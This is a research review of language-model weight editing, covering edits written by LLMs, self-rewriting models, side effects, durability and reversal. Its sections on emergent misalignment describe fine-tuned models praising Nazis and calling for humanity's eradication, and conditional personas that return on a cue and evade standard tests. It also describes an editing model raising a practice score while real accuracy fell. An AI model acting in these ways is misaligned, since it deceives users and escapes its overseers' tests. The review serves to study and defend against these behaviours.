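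Reading weights showed a similar limit. Astra and Opus 5.5 named the game that a trained network plays in 12 of 12 attempts, and fell to chance when the team shuffled the weights. Goedecke (2026), in *LLMs are not superhuman at reading and writing neural network weights*, showed that a few lines of code turn the network's first layer into a heatmap from which a person can recognise most of these games. When Goworek and colleagues trained networks on three games of their own, Astra recovered the layout of each board but mostly missed the rules. For a version of Whac-A-Mole it found all nine holes, yet believed that the player collects a mole by stepping on it. (The team also tried Astra as an auditor of tampered language models, with mixed success.)

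### Repairs without trial and error

*Can an LLM Actually Reason and Program about Neural Network's Weights* warns that a successful edit may come from search and not from understanding, because an editor that can run the model after each attempt may succeed by trial and error. In *WeightBench*, Marasini, Khadka and Rahimi (2026) tried to rule out search. Their benchmark has 42 tasks, and its software counts every run of the network, blocks gradients and gives a score of zero to any session that appears to break the rules. A task's score starts from the share of the possible improvement that the edit achieved, and a 10% drop in other abilities multiplies it by 0.8. The largest permitted edit lowers the score by a further 10%.

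The results depend heavily on the kind of task. Opus 5.5 scored 0.829 out of 1 for writing networks from scratch and 0.404 for repairing faulty ones. GPT-6.1-sol scored 0.863 and 0.571, although it skipped four of the thirteen repairs. Those four involved reasoning loops, the same kind of fault that Astra had fixed in Qwen. Opus 5.5 scored above zero on three of them and Sonnet 5.5 on one, while the other two models that attempted them scored zero on all four. On language models, no agent's repair came close to one fitted by gradient descent.

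This is the clearest evidence that written edits do not yet match training, but it has limits. For half of the tasks, the reference solution used information the agents didn't have, such as gradients on sample prompts, so some targets may be out of reach for any editor under these rules. Marasini and colleagues had not yet reviewed the suspected violations, which makes every score a lower bound, and they had no results for GPT-6 Astra or Fable 5.1. The agents also had less feedback than the editors in Skianis and Likas's study, who could test an idea on thousands of texts in all. Written edits seem to work better the more testing the editor can do, and much of what gradient descent offers is an efficient, systematic form of that feedback.

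Another experiment separates the effect of the language model's judgement from that of its tools. Bolla, Upadhayula and colleagues (2026), in *Can an LLM Repair a Language Model in Weight Space*, damaged five small models in known ways and let a language model, the editor, choose among ready-made projections similar to the one in ProFS. On the 70-million-weight Pythia model, the editor's choice restored accuracy to 65.6%, a fixed projection with no editor restored it to 66.2%, and automated search failed completely. With a more complicated fault, a script and the editor both raised average accuracy from 24.9% to 71.3%. In these tests, most of the repair came from the projection, and choosing it well added little.

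### An obstacle removed or an ability added

Takehi and colleagues described their result as removing an obstacle. Goedecke, responding to the excitement it caused, likewise argues that Qwen's problem was looping rather than poor mathematical ability. Syed's figures support this reading. The unedited model scores 41.0% on MATH-500 with reasoning switched off, so most of the rise after Astra's edit recovers an ability the model already shows in that mode. Syed does credit the edit with better reasoning at long budgets, where the score reached 52.1%, but that could also be ordinary long reasoning that now finishes.

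The failed attempt on Gemma 3 270M is consistent with the obstacle account, but a model that small may have had little mathematical ability to improve. Hennara, Hreden and colleagues (2026) ran a stronger test in *Edits Without Abilities*. They had Opus 5.5 edit Qwen3.5-0.8B, which also accepts images, to improve it at six tasks such as transcribing documents and reading handwriting. On English documents, errors per character fell from 0.67 to 0.36, mainly because the edit changed the first token of the answer, which decides whether the model writes a web page or plain text.

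On English handwriting, the share of wrong words fell by about 40% because the edit made the model put a space before each punctuation mark, as the reference transcripts do. The model read the letters about as well as before. Arabic handwriting was a more meaningful test because the model could barely read the script. Opus 5.5 calculated that even a perfect boost to the model's preferred token would raise the average probability of the correct token only from 0.269 to 0.30. One edit did reduce errors, by making the model more consistent on text it could already partly read. Hennara and colleagues note that gradient training on similar data has taught other small models to read Arabic, though they ran no such comparison here.

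Their mathematics task shows a related danger. Replies were limited to 256 tokens, and about two-thirds ran over, so the practice score mostly measured whether the model finished. When Opus 5.5 made the replies shorter, the practice score rose, but accuracy on a separate set of harder problems fell from 24.8% to 19.9% in one run and 17.1% in the other.

Some of the other results fit the obstacle account less well. Qwen2.5-7B counted letters correctly 85.7% of the time with sixteen examples in its prompt, and 100% of the time after Gemini's edit. Gemini had computed the answer from the spelling of every token in the vocabulary and written it into the weights. For two arithmetic tasks, it wrote circuits that handle numbers digit by digit. These were right on every unseen number, but they damaged the small model they were written into, raising its perplexity from 17.3 to 33.9 in one case and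 to 752,686 in the other. The Breakout networks started from zeros, so they had no hidden ability to release.

The evidence is easier to reconcile if an editor can add only abilities that someone can state as a program. It can add letter counting, doubling or a rule for moving a paddle because it can write down the procedure and translate it into weights. No such procedure is known for reading Arabic handwriting, and only a rough one is known for digits, which roughly fits Astra's 50%. An editor would be more useful if it could at least recognise such cases, but on WeightBench the Claude models did no better than guessing at telling a blocked ability from a missing one.

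The latest claim in this dispute comes from *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights* (Fan, He and colleagues, 2026), in which the open model Qwen3.5-27B edited itself. The model had access to its own weights, its graded answers to practice problems and up to twenty runs of itself. The software tested the model's edit once on reserved problems before submission, and in five of eight sessions the model withdrew its edit. The best of the three submitted edits raised accuracy on 490 unseen problems by 6.6 points, to 63.8%, and the next best raised it by 4.0 points. Both gains are far too large to be chance, even allowing for the number of sessions.

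The ability depended on model size. The two-billion-weight version made no edit. The four- and nine-billion-weight versions added random noise to their own weights, and the nine-billion version submitted an edit that cut its accuracy from 47.5% to zero.

Fan and colleagues see self-rewriting as a step towards models that keep improving themselves. The edits look like Astra's repair of Qwen. According to the model's output in one session, 80.5% of its answers had hit the token limit used there, but 96% of the finished ones were right. The edit that raised the score by 6.6 points added the same constant to one setting in every layer that uses linear attention, a form of attention that needs less computation, and fewer answers then ran out of tokens. The improvement is useful but shows no sign of new mathematics.

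In a second experiment, Fan and colleagues deliberately damaged a copy of the model by overwriting eight rows of one matrix with noise, after which the copy solved no problems. The undamaged model found the matrix and capped its extreme values, which raised the copy's score to 33.0%, compared with 58.5% before the damage. It also capped values in nineteen healthy matrices. Capping only the damaged one would have given 55.0%.

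Fan and colleagues compared their edited models with the unedited model, but not with a fine-tuned one. Syed stopped the 0.8-billion-weight model's loops by training it on fifty of its own answers, but nobody has yet run that baseline on the 27-billion-weight model.

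## What else changes: side effects of each method

A change that works as intended can still do harm elsewhere. The model may lose an ability. For example, the alignment fixes from Chen and colleagues' agents made small models worse at following instructions. The model may also change its answers about facts that nobody edited, as GPT-J did about other properties of an edited subject. Its safeguards may weaken, so that it complies with requests it used to refuse. Its character may also change, so that it gives hostile or reckless answers on subjects the training did not cover.

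Researchers have mostly tested fine-tuned models for changes in character, and edited models for lost abilities and changed facts. A method may seem free of a side effect because few people have tested for it.

### Insecure code and broad misalignment

Betley and colleagues (2025) found the best-known case of fine-tuning changing a model's character. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which a user asks for help with code and the assistant supplies insecure code without saying so, although the user did not ask for insecure code. In conversations unrelated to code, the resulting model praised Nazis, gave dangerous medical advice and called for the eradication of humanity. The team named this effect emergent misalignment.

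A judge model scored each answer from 0 to 100 for alignment and for coherence. An answer counted as misaligned if it scored below 30 for alignment and at least 50 for coherence, which excluded gibberish. Nadaf (2026) recounts in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* that the misalignment rate was 20% on eight questions the team had selected but 6% on 48 it had fixed in advance.

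Two control datasets helped narrow down the cause. One paired the same requests with secure code, and the other kept the insecure code but had the user request it for a legitimate purpose, such as teaching a security class. Neither made GPT-4o broadly misaligned on the standard questions, so the insecure code alone was not enough to cause the effect. The important difference seemed to be what the replies implied about the assistant's intentions.

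How strong the effect is depends on the model and the data. Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, fine-tuned eight open models on each of thirteen datasets and tested them on 3,202 items covering eight behaviours, including deception, discrimination and sycophancy. For each dataset, they left out test items on the subject of the training. If a behaviour's rate was r before training and r′ after, its shift is

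(r′ − r) / (1 − r)

A rise in deception from 60% to 80% is a shift of 0.5, because it uses up half of the room that was left. These are the averages over all thirteen datasets for five of the models:

| Model | Mean shift, all behaviours | Shift in deception | Change in ability (points) | Change in coherent answers (points) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ministral-3-14B | 0.565 | 0.641 | −6.7 | −23.0 |
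| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.306 | 0.446 | −1.7 | −11.1 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.236 | 0.408 | +1.0 | −26.5 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 0.079 | 0.425 | +0.3 | −0.9 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 0.001 | 0.005 | +0.2 | −0.1 |

Control models trained on the same prompts with good replies hardly shifted, so fine-tuning alone did not cause the shift in the other models. Refusal rates changed by at most 6.3 points on average, which suggests that a change of character is distinct from a general loss of safeguards. Part of Ministral's high score may reflect lost ability, since a less capable model also gets more facts wrong. The near-zero result for Qwen3.8-27B may come from its unusual design, because in 48 of its 64 layers the LoRA training did not change the parts that combine information across tokens. Each model was trained only once on each dataset.

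Insecure code was one of the weaker datasets for causing misalignment. The average rate of misaligned answers across these eight models was 0.00 on the eight original questions. Bad advice often has a stronger effect. In *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026), fine-tuning Llama 3.3 70B on risky financial data raised its rate of misaligned answers from 0 to 40.7% and lowered its score on an honesty test from 56.3% to 46.2%.

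### Why a narrow dataset has broad effects

Nadaf contrasts two explanations for why fine-tuning on a narrow task also changes unrelated behaviour. On the inference account, the training examples are evidence about their author. Someone who hides flaws in code is probably reckless about other things too, so the model comes to write like such a person on every subject. On the accumulation account, gradient descent strengthens whatever directions help with the narrow task, and some of them happen to affect unrelated behaviour.

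To test the inference account, Nadaf looked for a representation of the author in Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct before any harmful training. Nadaf ran the same reply through the model twice, once after a system prompt that described the speaker as dangerously reckless and once after one that described the speaker as careful. Any difference in the residual stream over the reply therefore came from the description. Nadaf extracted the four main directions of this difference separately for code and three other subjects. The four sets overlapped by 0.51 on average, on a scale where identical sets score 1 and random ones score 0.0008.

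Adding these directions to the untouched model's activity produced up to 45.4% misaligned answers, while a random vector of the same size produced none. The model could therefore write as a broadly harmful author before anyone trained it to. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) also found that a model's internal activity on the test questions before fine-tuning could predict how aligned its answers would be afterwards. They varied the learning schedule to look for a solution that fitted the narrow data equally well with less broad misalignment, but did not find a strong one.

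Other measurements in Nadaf's study fit the inference account less well. The first training step on insecure code moved the model towards misaligned answers slightly more than the first step on the educational version, but a step on harmless chat moved it further than either. After 375 steps, models trained on insecure code gave misaligned answers 1.8% to 5.2% of the time, and those trained on the educational version 4.5% to 8.0%, the reverse of what Betley and colleagues found. Implied intent may therefore explain only a small part of the effect, at least in this model.

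### Inoculation prompting

If the examples change the model by revealing something about who wrote them, a developer could supply an innocent explanation for them. In *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) add a system prompt to the training data that asks for the unwanted trait, then remove that prompt when the model is in use. In a simple test, they trained GPT-4.1 on mathematics answers written in Spanish and in capital letters, with the system prompt "You always speak in Spanish." Without the prompt, the model answered other questions in English but still often used capitals.

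The training loss probably explains this. Training pushes up a token's score in proportion to one minus the token's probability. If the model gives a Spanish word a probability of 10% without the prompt and 90% with it, the prompt cuts the push to a ninth. Training with the prompt therefore does little to make the model speak Spanish in general, but it still teaches the capitals, which the prompt doesn't mention.

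Tan and colleagues found that one prompt, "You are a malicious, evil assistant", nearly eliminated emergent misalignment from three datasets, including the insecure code, while the models still learned the narrow behaviour. A prompt stating that the model's code often has subtle errors also worked, but a closely matched one that didn't mention errors did not. The method needs no extra data, and inoculated models were not significantly worse than ordinary fine-tuned ones at following instructions. One unexplained side effect was that inoculating GPT-4.1 against Spanish also made it learn to write in capitals less well.

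The more serious side effect is that the trait may remain in the model and reappear in response to a cue. Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional misalignment*, trained GPT-4.1 on questions about personal details, such as a favourite composer, with answers that matched Hitler's biography. Without inoculation, the model gave its name as Hitler 31% of the time. With the inoculation prompt "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character" in the training data, most of the trained models did so at most 1% of the time. But when they were given the same prompt after training, the rate was close to 100%. Even the opposite instruction, never to adopt unexpected characters, often brought the persona back.

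Training on the model's own answers reduces this problem but doesn't eliminate it. In a test with deliberately wrong trivia answers, the inoculation prompt brought out misaligned replies about 12% of the time when GPT-4.1 had written the training answers and about 22% when another model had. Mixing other data into the training may also help. *Self-Modeling Interventions can Modulate Emergent Misalignment* (2026) reports that adding the model's self-reports to one dataset worked better than inoculation, but the highest dose required 50% more training examples.

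### Adding or removing a direction during training

A developer can also supply the unwanted trait as a vector. Runjin Chen and colleagues (2025) extract persona vectors, directions in a model's activations for traits such as sycophancy or malice. In preventative steering, the developer adds αv to the residual stream at every token during training, where v is a persona vector and α is its strength, and removes it before deployment. *Inoculation Adapters* (2026) tried strengths of 1 and 5 and found that 5 worked better.

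Adding malice during training can prevent the model from learning it. Suppose the harmful examples fit best when the activity along the malice direction is 5, and the model starts at 1. Ordinary training changes the weights until they add the missing 4. If the trainer adds a vector that supplies the 4, the examples already fit, so training doesn't need to change the weights, and the activity returns to 1 when the vector is removed. If the trainer subtracts 4 instead, the activity starts at −3 and the weights have to add 8, so the activity is 9 when the vector is removed.

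Subtracting a direction can be harmful. Nadaf cites an experiment by Drake and Eberstadt in which steering a model with seven billion weights away from the persona direction during training raised misalignment from 24% to 51%. They ran each condition only once.

In *In-Training Defenses against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models* (2025), adding the vector reduced misalignment by about 95%, and computing it took less than an hour on one GPU. A penalty for changing the model's predictions worked equally well. The paper still recommends mixing in carefully selected safety examples, because this also preserved the model's ability to learn harmless tasks. According to *Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering* (2026), the original work on preventative steering favoured the method for retaining capability but did not test whether the model still refused harmful requests.

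A trainer can instead remove the direction. Concept ablation fine-tuning, which Casademunt, Juang and colleagues introduced in 2025, sets the activity along chosen directions to zero throughout training. In the arithmetic above, the activity would be 0 whatever the weights supplied, so gradient descent could not lower the loss by changing them in that direction. According to Nadaf, the method cut misalignment about tenfold, but finding the directions required comparing the original model with a fully trained, misaligned one.

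Nadaf avoided that requirement by using the persona directions from the untouched model. Removing them during training on bad advice cut misaligned answers from 27.7% to 0.0%, while removing random directions left the rate at 27.5%. But the share of replies giving the kind of bad advice the model was being trained on also fell, from 90.2% to zero. The method may therefore have kept the model from learning the bad advice at all, not just from generalising it. Nadaf did not test the treated model's general abilities.

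Knowing the directions in the activity helped little in changing the weights. Blocking them in the gradient instead of the activity had almost no effect (26.6% against 26.7%), and three edits to already trained models also failed. In one edit, the persona component made up only 0.3% of the total weight change, so subtracting it removed almost nothing. All three edits used the same simple method to translate directions in the activity into directions in the weights, and a better method might work better.

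### How repeated edits make a model collapse

A single ROME edit slightly disturbs the outputs for other keys, and each further edit adds its own disturbance. After n edits, the output for an old key k has moved by

Δ₁k + Δ₂k + … + Δₙk

In the two-by-two example, one ROME edit shifted the output for the common key (1, 0) by 0.4, while the output had a length of 1. A hundred shifts of that size would typically add up to 0.4 × √100 = 4 if their directions were unrelated, and to 40 if they all pointed the same way. The shifts in a real model are much smaller relative to its outputs, but they accumulate in the same way, and after enough edits the total shift is larger than the original output.

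Later edits also start from a damaged model, so the search for a new target value runs through layers that earlier edits have disturbed. When a method edits several layers, as MEMIT does, changes to the first edited layer alter the keys in the others, but the matrix C still describes the original model. Overfitting adds to the damage by making each edit larger than necessary, which is why early stopping helped AlphaEdit in tests by Gupta and colleagues.

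Li, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Should We Really Edit Language Models?*, recorded the collapse. They edited one CounterFact fact after another into Llama 2 7B and other models of the time. This was Llama's accuracy on the MMLU exam questions:

| Number of edits | ROME | MEMIT | PMET | MEND |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 45.9% | 45.9% | 45.9% | 45.9% |
| 20 | 44.2% | 45.8% | 45.9% | 45.8% |
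| 50 | 27.0% | 45.7% | 45.9% | 45.9% |
| 100 | 0.1% | 44.3% | 45.9% | 45.8% |
| 500 | – | 0% | 45.6% | 45.8% |
| 1,000 | – | 0% | 45.7% | 45.7% |

Guessing among four options would score 25%, so a score near zero means the model no longer gave usable answers. On a school math problem whose answer is 366, Llama was right after 10 ROME edits, answered 9 after 50, and printed "4." repeatedly after 100. After 10,000 edits with ROME, MEMIT or PMET, models returned empty text or random characters for any input.

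PMET, a relative of MEMIT, looks safe in this table, but it reduced Mistral 7B's scores to zero within 20 edits. The study's text at one point lists MEND among the methods that degrade the model, but its own results contradict this. Li and colleagues measured only abilities, not whether the model had learned the new facts, so a method that changes very little will score well even if its edits fail.

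Li and colleagues concluded that even a few dozen edits weaken a model's safety, based on lower scores on TruthfulQA and ToxiGen. TruthfulQA tests whether a model picks true answers over common misconceptions, and ToxiGen tests whether it can classify statements as toxic or not. Neither measures whether a model refuses harmful requests. With many editing methods, the scores rose again at 100 edits, which Li and colleagues attribute to severe damage to the model. ToxiGen has only two possible answers, so a broken model could gain points by guessing.

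With newer editors, models collapse after thousands of edits instead of dozens, as Yang and colleagues found when they tested AlphaEdit, UltraEdit and RLEdit. These editors have improved less at leaving other facts unchanged. When Jeong and colleagues repeated the CounterFact test, AlphaEdit still altered most of Llama's predictions about similar subjects.

### When a frontier model writes the edit

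An editor that can test its work might notice and repair such damage. *Training Vision Models for LLM-Driven Weight-Space Programming* tested this on image classifiers. GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 received requests such as moving one bird species to another class or fixing the classifier's errors on sketches. They had five or eight example images for each request and 64 reference images whose predictions were supposed to stay the same. They could run the network 20 times and make eight edits, without gradients.

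The score for each edit was its success rate on new images minus its rate of side effects. On ordinary classifiers, Astra averaged 0.63 and Opus 0.60. When the classifiers' original training had included practice edits of this kind, the averages rose to 0.74 and 0.72.

The edits lowered overall accuracy in both cases. The first edit achieved most of the final score but lowered accuracy on the full test set by 5 to 10 points with Astra and about 10 with Opus. Later edits recovered much of the loss, but accuracy still ended 3 to 4 points below the unedited network's. The small reference set may be part of the reason, because a loss of 3 or 4 points corresponds to only two or three of its 64 images, which is hard to distinguish from chance.

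The study tested image classifiers, and its main comparison did not include one corrected by fine-tuning on the same images, so the results cannot show whether fine-tuning would have done less harm. Side effects also occur in language models, where some of the edits in the study by Skianis and Likas interfered with neighbouring tasks.

### Damage that common tests miss

Many benchmarks need only a letter or a number as the answer, so they can miss damage that shows up in longer answers. Suppose an edit gives the model a 1% chance, at each token, of making an error that ruins the answer. A one-token answer would then fail 1% of the time, while a 200-token answer would fail about 87% of the time (1 − 0.99²⁰⁰).

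Perplexity is no better at catching this kind of damage. During the measurement, the model gets the correct text after every token, so errors cannot build up. Perplexity also averages over all tokens, which can hide a large change to a few of them. Suppose an edit makes one in every 1,000 tokens 1,000 times less likely and leaves the rest unchanged. The average loss rises by ln(1000)/1000, or about 0.0069, which raises a perplexity of 10 to only 10.07. That one token could be the word that starts a refusal. The edit against lying, for example, passed a perplexity check and still made models worse at following instructions.

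Tests for misalignment can miss damage because their questions lack the cue that triggers it. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4o on recipes, 20% of which were fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient. The model gave no misaligned answers to the standard questions and was as truthful as before on TruthfulQA. When the user was bored on a fishing trip instead of a road trip, 8.7% of the answers were misaligned. GPT-4o trained on a mix of insecure code and ordinary chat gave misaligned answers less than 0.4% of the time, even when 90% of the data was insecure code. With a system prompt that asked for answers in the form of a Python string, the rate was 22.3% when only 20% of the data was insecure code.

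Models with the same overall rate can also behave differently. Domingues and colleagues compared pairs of fine-tuned models with identical rates on the eight original questions. In 68% of the pairs, the two models' shifts in at least one behaviour differed by more than 0.20, most often in deception. Fine-tuning on the insecure code that gave a rate of 0.00 on those questions still shifted discrimination by 0.18.

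### What a fair comparison would hold equal

A fair comparison of side effects first requires equal success on the target. Side effects usually grow with the strength of a change, so a method can look harmless because it did not do much. Researchers could adjust the strength of each method until both succeed on, say, 95% of the same new questions, or report side effects at several strengths. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* instead matched side effects and compared how well each method generalised.

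A fair comparison also gives both methods the same data, including any paraphrases and examples of what should stay unchanged. Both should make the same number of changes on the same schedule, either all at once or one after another, because the collapse of ROME and the poor early results for fine-tuning both came from adding facts one at a time. The control for fine-tuning is a model fine-tuned on the same prompts with harmless replies, and the control for editing is a placebo edit of the same size.

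Which method looks best can depend on which side effects are tested. Recent activation steering methods beat prompting on a standard benchmark, but *Does Steering Break Your Model?* (2026) measured eleven kinds of side effect and found that none of the methods had a better overall trade-off than prompting. For weight changes, the tests should include long free-form answers, facts about similar subjects, harmful requests and the questions used to test for emergent misalignment, asked both with and without cues from the training data or the edit. They also need enough questions to detect a three-point drop in accuracy, which takes roughly 700 when accuracy is 80%.

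## Do the changes last, and can they be undone?

Most of the tests so far examine a model soon after a change. But a developer who corrects a fact may later fine-tune the same model for a new product, and the correction may not survive. If the correction was a mistake, the developer will want to reverse it. And if the developer was trying to remove something, such as knowledge useful for cyberattacks, someone else may be able to restore it.

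### Fine-tuning an edited model

Cheng, Youssef and colleagues (2025), in *Can Fine-Tuning Erase Your Edits?*, wrote 100 to 10,000 facts into GPT-J, GPT-2 XL and two Llama models with MEMIT or AlphaEdit. They then fine-tuned the edited models on 170,000 commonsense reasoning questions and tested the facts again. They used full fine-tuning, LoRA or a close variant of LoRA called DoRA. These are the success rates for 1,000 ZsRE facts:

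| Model and editor | Before fine-tuning | After LoRA | After full fine-tuning |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-J, MEMIT | 99.1% | 84.5% | 98.7% |
| GPT-J, AlphaEdit | 99.3% | 84.7% | 99.0% |
| GPT-2 XL, MEMIT | 77.9% | 43.5% | 81.2% |
| GPT-2 XL, AlphaEdit | 93.1% | 54.5% | 24.7% |
| Llama 2 7B, MEMIT | 51.4% | 46.5% | 10.2% |
| Llama 2 7B, AlphaEdit | 93.2% | 50.5% | 24.4% |

No kind of fine-tuning preserved edits well in every model. Full fine-tuning removed most edits in Llama 2 but few in GPT-J, where LoRA removed more. The training data also mattered. With 100 MEMIT edits in GPT-J, edit success was 89.9% after DoRA training on the commonsense questions and 75.6% after DoRA training on HotpotQA, a set of questions that require factual knowledge.

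Cheng and colleagues conclude that AlphaEdit edits decay faster than MEMIT edits. AlphaEdit lost far more in Llama 2 after LoRA and in GPT-2 XL after full fine-tuning, but it started higher and finished level or ahead in five of the table's six comparisons. Its faster decay becomes a practical disadvantage with more edits. With 10,000 edited facts in GPT-J, AlphaEdit scored 50.0% after LoRA and MEMIT scored 66.5%.

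The team suggests that AlphaEdit is fragile because it writes in directions that the model's existing knowledge hardly uses. They did not test this, and the algebra of a gradient step is evidence against it. A step changes a matrix only along the keys in the training data, so it should barely alter directions in which those keys have small components. Changes in other layers are another possible cause. In the earlier two-by-two example, the ROME edit left the second row of the matrix at (0.4, 2.6), which gives 3 for the key (1, 1). If training in an earlier layer shifts that key to (1, 0.5), the output drops to 1.7, even though the edited matrix has not changed.

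Another of the study's measures is hard to accept. For 10,000 MEMIT edits on CounterFact in GPT-J, the study reports that 22.4% of the successful edits failed after LoRA, but that the overall success rate fell by only 4.8 points. It attributes the difference to other edits that began to work. But 99.1% of the edits already worked before LoRA, so fewer than 1% could have begun to work afterward, which is too few to make up the difference.

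### Edited facts and facts from pre-training

Fine-tuning can also erase things a model learned in pre-training, so a fair test compares how well the model retains edited facts and facts it already knew. In *On the Retention of Edited Knowledge in Fine-Tuned Language Models*, Wen and Zhang (2025) edited 50 facts and tracked 100 others that the model already knew. They made the edits with ROME, MEMIT, fine-tuning of one matrix in one layer, and MALMEN, a method that trains an auxiliary network to produce edits. They then fine-tuned the models on web text, CounterFact-style statements, film reviews or instructions, leaving out texts that shared key words with the edited facts.

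Editing itself cut recall of the pre-trained facts in GPT-2 XL from 100% to about 80%, but the later fine-tuning left it there. The edited facts generally fared worse. ROME and MEMIT edits were the least durable in three of the four kinds of training, but ROME edits lasted best when the training data looked like CounterFact. MALMEN edits lasted as well as the pre-trained facts except on the CounterFact-style data, where facts added by fine-tuning also did badly. So a fact put into the weights by gradient descent does not always last, at least when the training used a single statement.

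The model's confidence in a fact did not predict how long the fact would last. After a ROME edit, the model gave the new answer a probability above 99%, compared with about 60% for facts from pre-training, yet the pre-trained facts lasted longer. Wen and Zhang suspect that they lasted longer because they appeared in many wordings during pre-training and are stored across many layers. If so, synthetic documents should make a new fact last longer than a single sentence does, but the study did not test them.

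When fine-tuning erases an edit, the old answer usually doesn't come back, so further training is a poor way to reverse an edit. For example, GPT-2 XL originally named Microsoft as the developer of Windows Mobile 6.5, with a probability of 25.8%. ROME changed the answer to Apple, with a probability of 99.2%. After two epochs of fine-tuning on web text, the top answers were Intel, Nokia and Google.

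### Sparing the edited layers

Cheng and colleagues report that training only the unedited layers, which a developer might do to protect the edits, damages them more than training all layers. They wrote 100 CounterFact facts into Llama 2 with AlphaEdit and give a success rate of 98% after training all layers, 72% after training only the unedited layers and 66% after training only the edited ones. With 1,000 facts, the rates were 90.55%, 60.3% and 57.8%. They attribute this to each layer having to change more when fewer are trained.

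However, the figures for training all layers look wrong. Elsewhere, the study reports 66% after LoRA, 61% after DoRA and 48% after full fine-tuning for the same model, editor and 100 facts, and between 48.6% and 56.9% for 1,000 facts. The 98% and 90.55% are identical to its results for GPT-2 XL after DoRA, so a copying error seems likely. Based on the other Llama 2 figures, training only the unedited layers did slightly less harm than training all layers.

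That would agree with Wen and Zhang's finding that freezing the edited layer helps preserve edits. They edited layer 1 of GPT-2 XL, which has 48 layers, and trained only the layers beyond a chosen point. Retention improved as they moved that point deeper, and when they trained only the layers after 40, edited facts lasted as well as pre-trained ones. In another test, they edited layer 10 and trained five neighbouring layers at a time. Retention was worst when those five were centred on layer 10. However, freezing layers makes training take longer and leaves the model less room to learn, and if every layer had been edited, there would be none left to train.

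### Edits on top of edits

Later edits can also displace earlier ones. *Generalizable Lifelong Model Editing via Preference Optimization* (2026) tested AlphaEdit after 1,000 sequential edits and found that it did fairly well on the last 200 facts but much worse on the first 200. *HiEdit* (2026) describes the same pattern in Llama 3 8B over sequences of up to 20,000 edits, for AlphaEdit, RLEdit and ordinary fine-tuning.

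Changing the same fact repeatedly is harder still. *The Model Agreed, But Didn't Learn* (Gu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) wrote 1,000 facts into Llama 3 8B, overwrote them with contradictory ones, and then wrote the first set in again. It tested the model with multiple-choice questions that listed the model's original answer next to the edited one. With AlphaEdit, the model chose the edited answer 79.4% of the time after the first round but only 56.8% after the third, although the target was the same. RLEdit and UltraEdit also scored lower after the third round than after the first, but their first-round scores were barely above the unedited model's 33.7%.

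Gu and colleagues attribute the drop to residues that conflicting edits leave behind. Cumulative damage from editing in general may explain part of it, because the model had received a total of 3,000 edits by the third round.

### Undoing a change with a stored difference

Fine-tuning and direct edits can both be fully reversed by subtracting the weight difference, if the model hasn't been changed since. They differ here only in storage. A rank-one edit takes up very little space, while the difference from full fine-tuning can be as large as the model. In practice, keeping the old values is safer than subtracting, because low-precision arithmetic leaves rounding errors. An edit that sets weights to zero can be undone only from a saved record, because the old values can't be computed from the zeros.

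If a model is trained further after an edit, subtracting the edit from its weights gives neither the original model nor the one that the same training would have produced without the edit. Suppose a network multiplies its input by two weights, both equal to 1. An edit raises the first weight to 3, so an input of 1 gives 3. Later training on a new task, which requires an output of 6, doubles the second weight. Subtracting the edit returns the first weight to 1, so the output becomes 1 × 2 = 2, whereas the original output was 1 and the new task needs 6. Subtraction can still work roughly when the two changes affect different inputs, which is why task arithmetic often succeeds. The only exact remedy is to restore the weights from before the edit and repeat the later training.

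### Undoing an edit with another edit

Someone without the old weights can try to restore the old fact with a second edit. Caddeo, Sanguinetti and Atzori (2026) tested this on CounterFact facts in *On Reversibility as Language Model Behavioral Property in Parametric Knowledge Editing*, making the second edit immediately after the first. With ROME, GPT-J again gave the original answer a higher probability than the replacement on 99.9% of the edited prompts and 97.9% of paraphrases.

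For ROME, the formula shows what such an undo leaves behind. Both edits use the same key k and the same covariance C, so they have the same row and simply add up. If the first edit sets the layer's output to v₁ and the second sets it to v₂, the total change is

(v₂ − Wk)(C⁻¹k)ᵀ / (kᵀC⁻¹k)

where W is the original matrix. The total is zero only if v₂ equals the original output Wk. But the gradient search for v₂ looks for a vector that produces the old answer, and many vectors do. In the two-by-two example, Wk is (1, 1). If the search ends at (1, 1.5), the second row keeps a leftover change of (0.1, 0.4).

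Caddeo and colleagues measured the remaining effects in GPT-J by asking it about similar subjects and comparing its perplexity with the original model's. They also tested FT-L, which here means fine-tuning only one layer.

| Method | Similar subjects, after the edit | Similar subjects, after the undo | Median rise in perplexity after the undo |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ROME | 79.0% | 83.9% | 0.04% |
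| MEMIT | 81.3% | 83.5% | 0.03% |
| FT-L | 10.2% | 99.3% | 7.9% |

FT-L's 99.3%, the highest score, is probably an overcorrection, since unedited GPT-J scored 83.5% on this kind of test in the MEMIT experiments described earlier. The test uses similar subjects that share the edited subject's old answer. For an edit that changes Danielle Darrieux's mother tongue from French to English, these are other French speakers, such as Montesquieu. Training the model to answer "French" again seems to have made it more likely to answer "French" for everyone.

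ROME edits to the same four facts out of 1,000, two of them about twin cities, made both GPT-J and GPT-2 XL collapse. Undoing the edit did not repair the models, and for two of the facts it raised average perplexity further.

*Tracing and Reversing Edits in LLMs* (Youssef, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to reverse an edit without the old weights or a record of the edit's content, provided the defender knows which matrix was edited. Any matrix is a sum of rank-one pieces that can be ranked by size. A ROME edit is so strong that it dominates the largest pieces, so the method deletes up to fifteen of them. At best, this restored the original next token for 94.5% of edits to GPT-2 XL, about 80% for GPT-J and Llama 3 8B, and 63% for Qwen2.5 7B. On Qwen, about a quarter of the edits still worked afterwards.

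### Can removed knowledge come back?

A model that no longer gives an answer may still contain it. Deeb and Roger (2024) test for this in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?* After a removal procedure, they fine-tune the model on some of the facts targeted for removal, then ask about others that nobody could guess from the first group. If the model answers correctly, those other facts must still have been in its weights. For facts learned in pre-training, the fine-tuning recovered 88% of the original accuracy.

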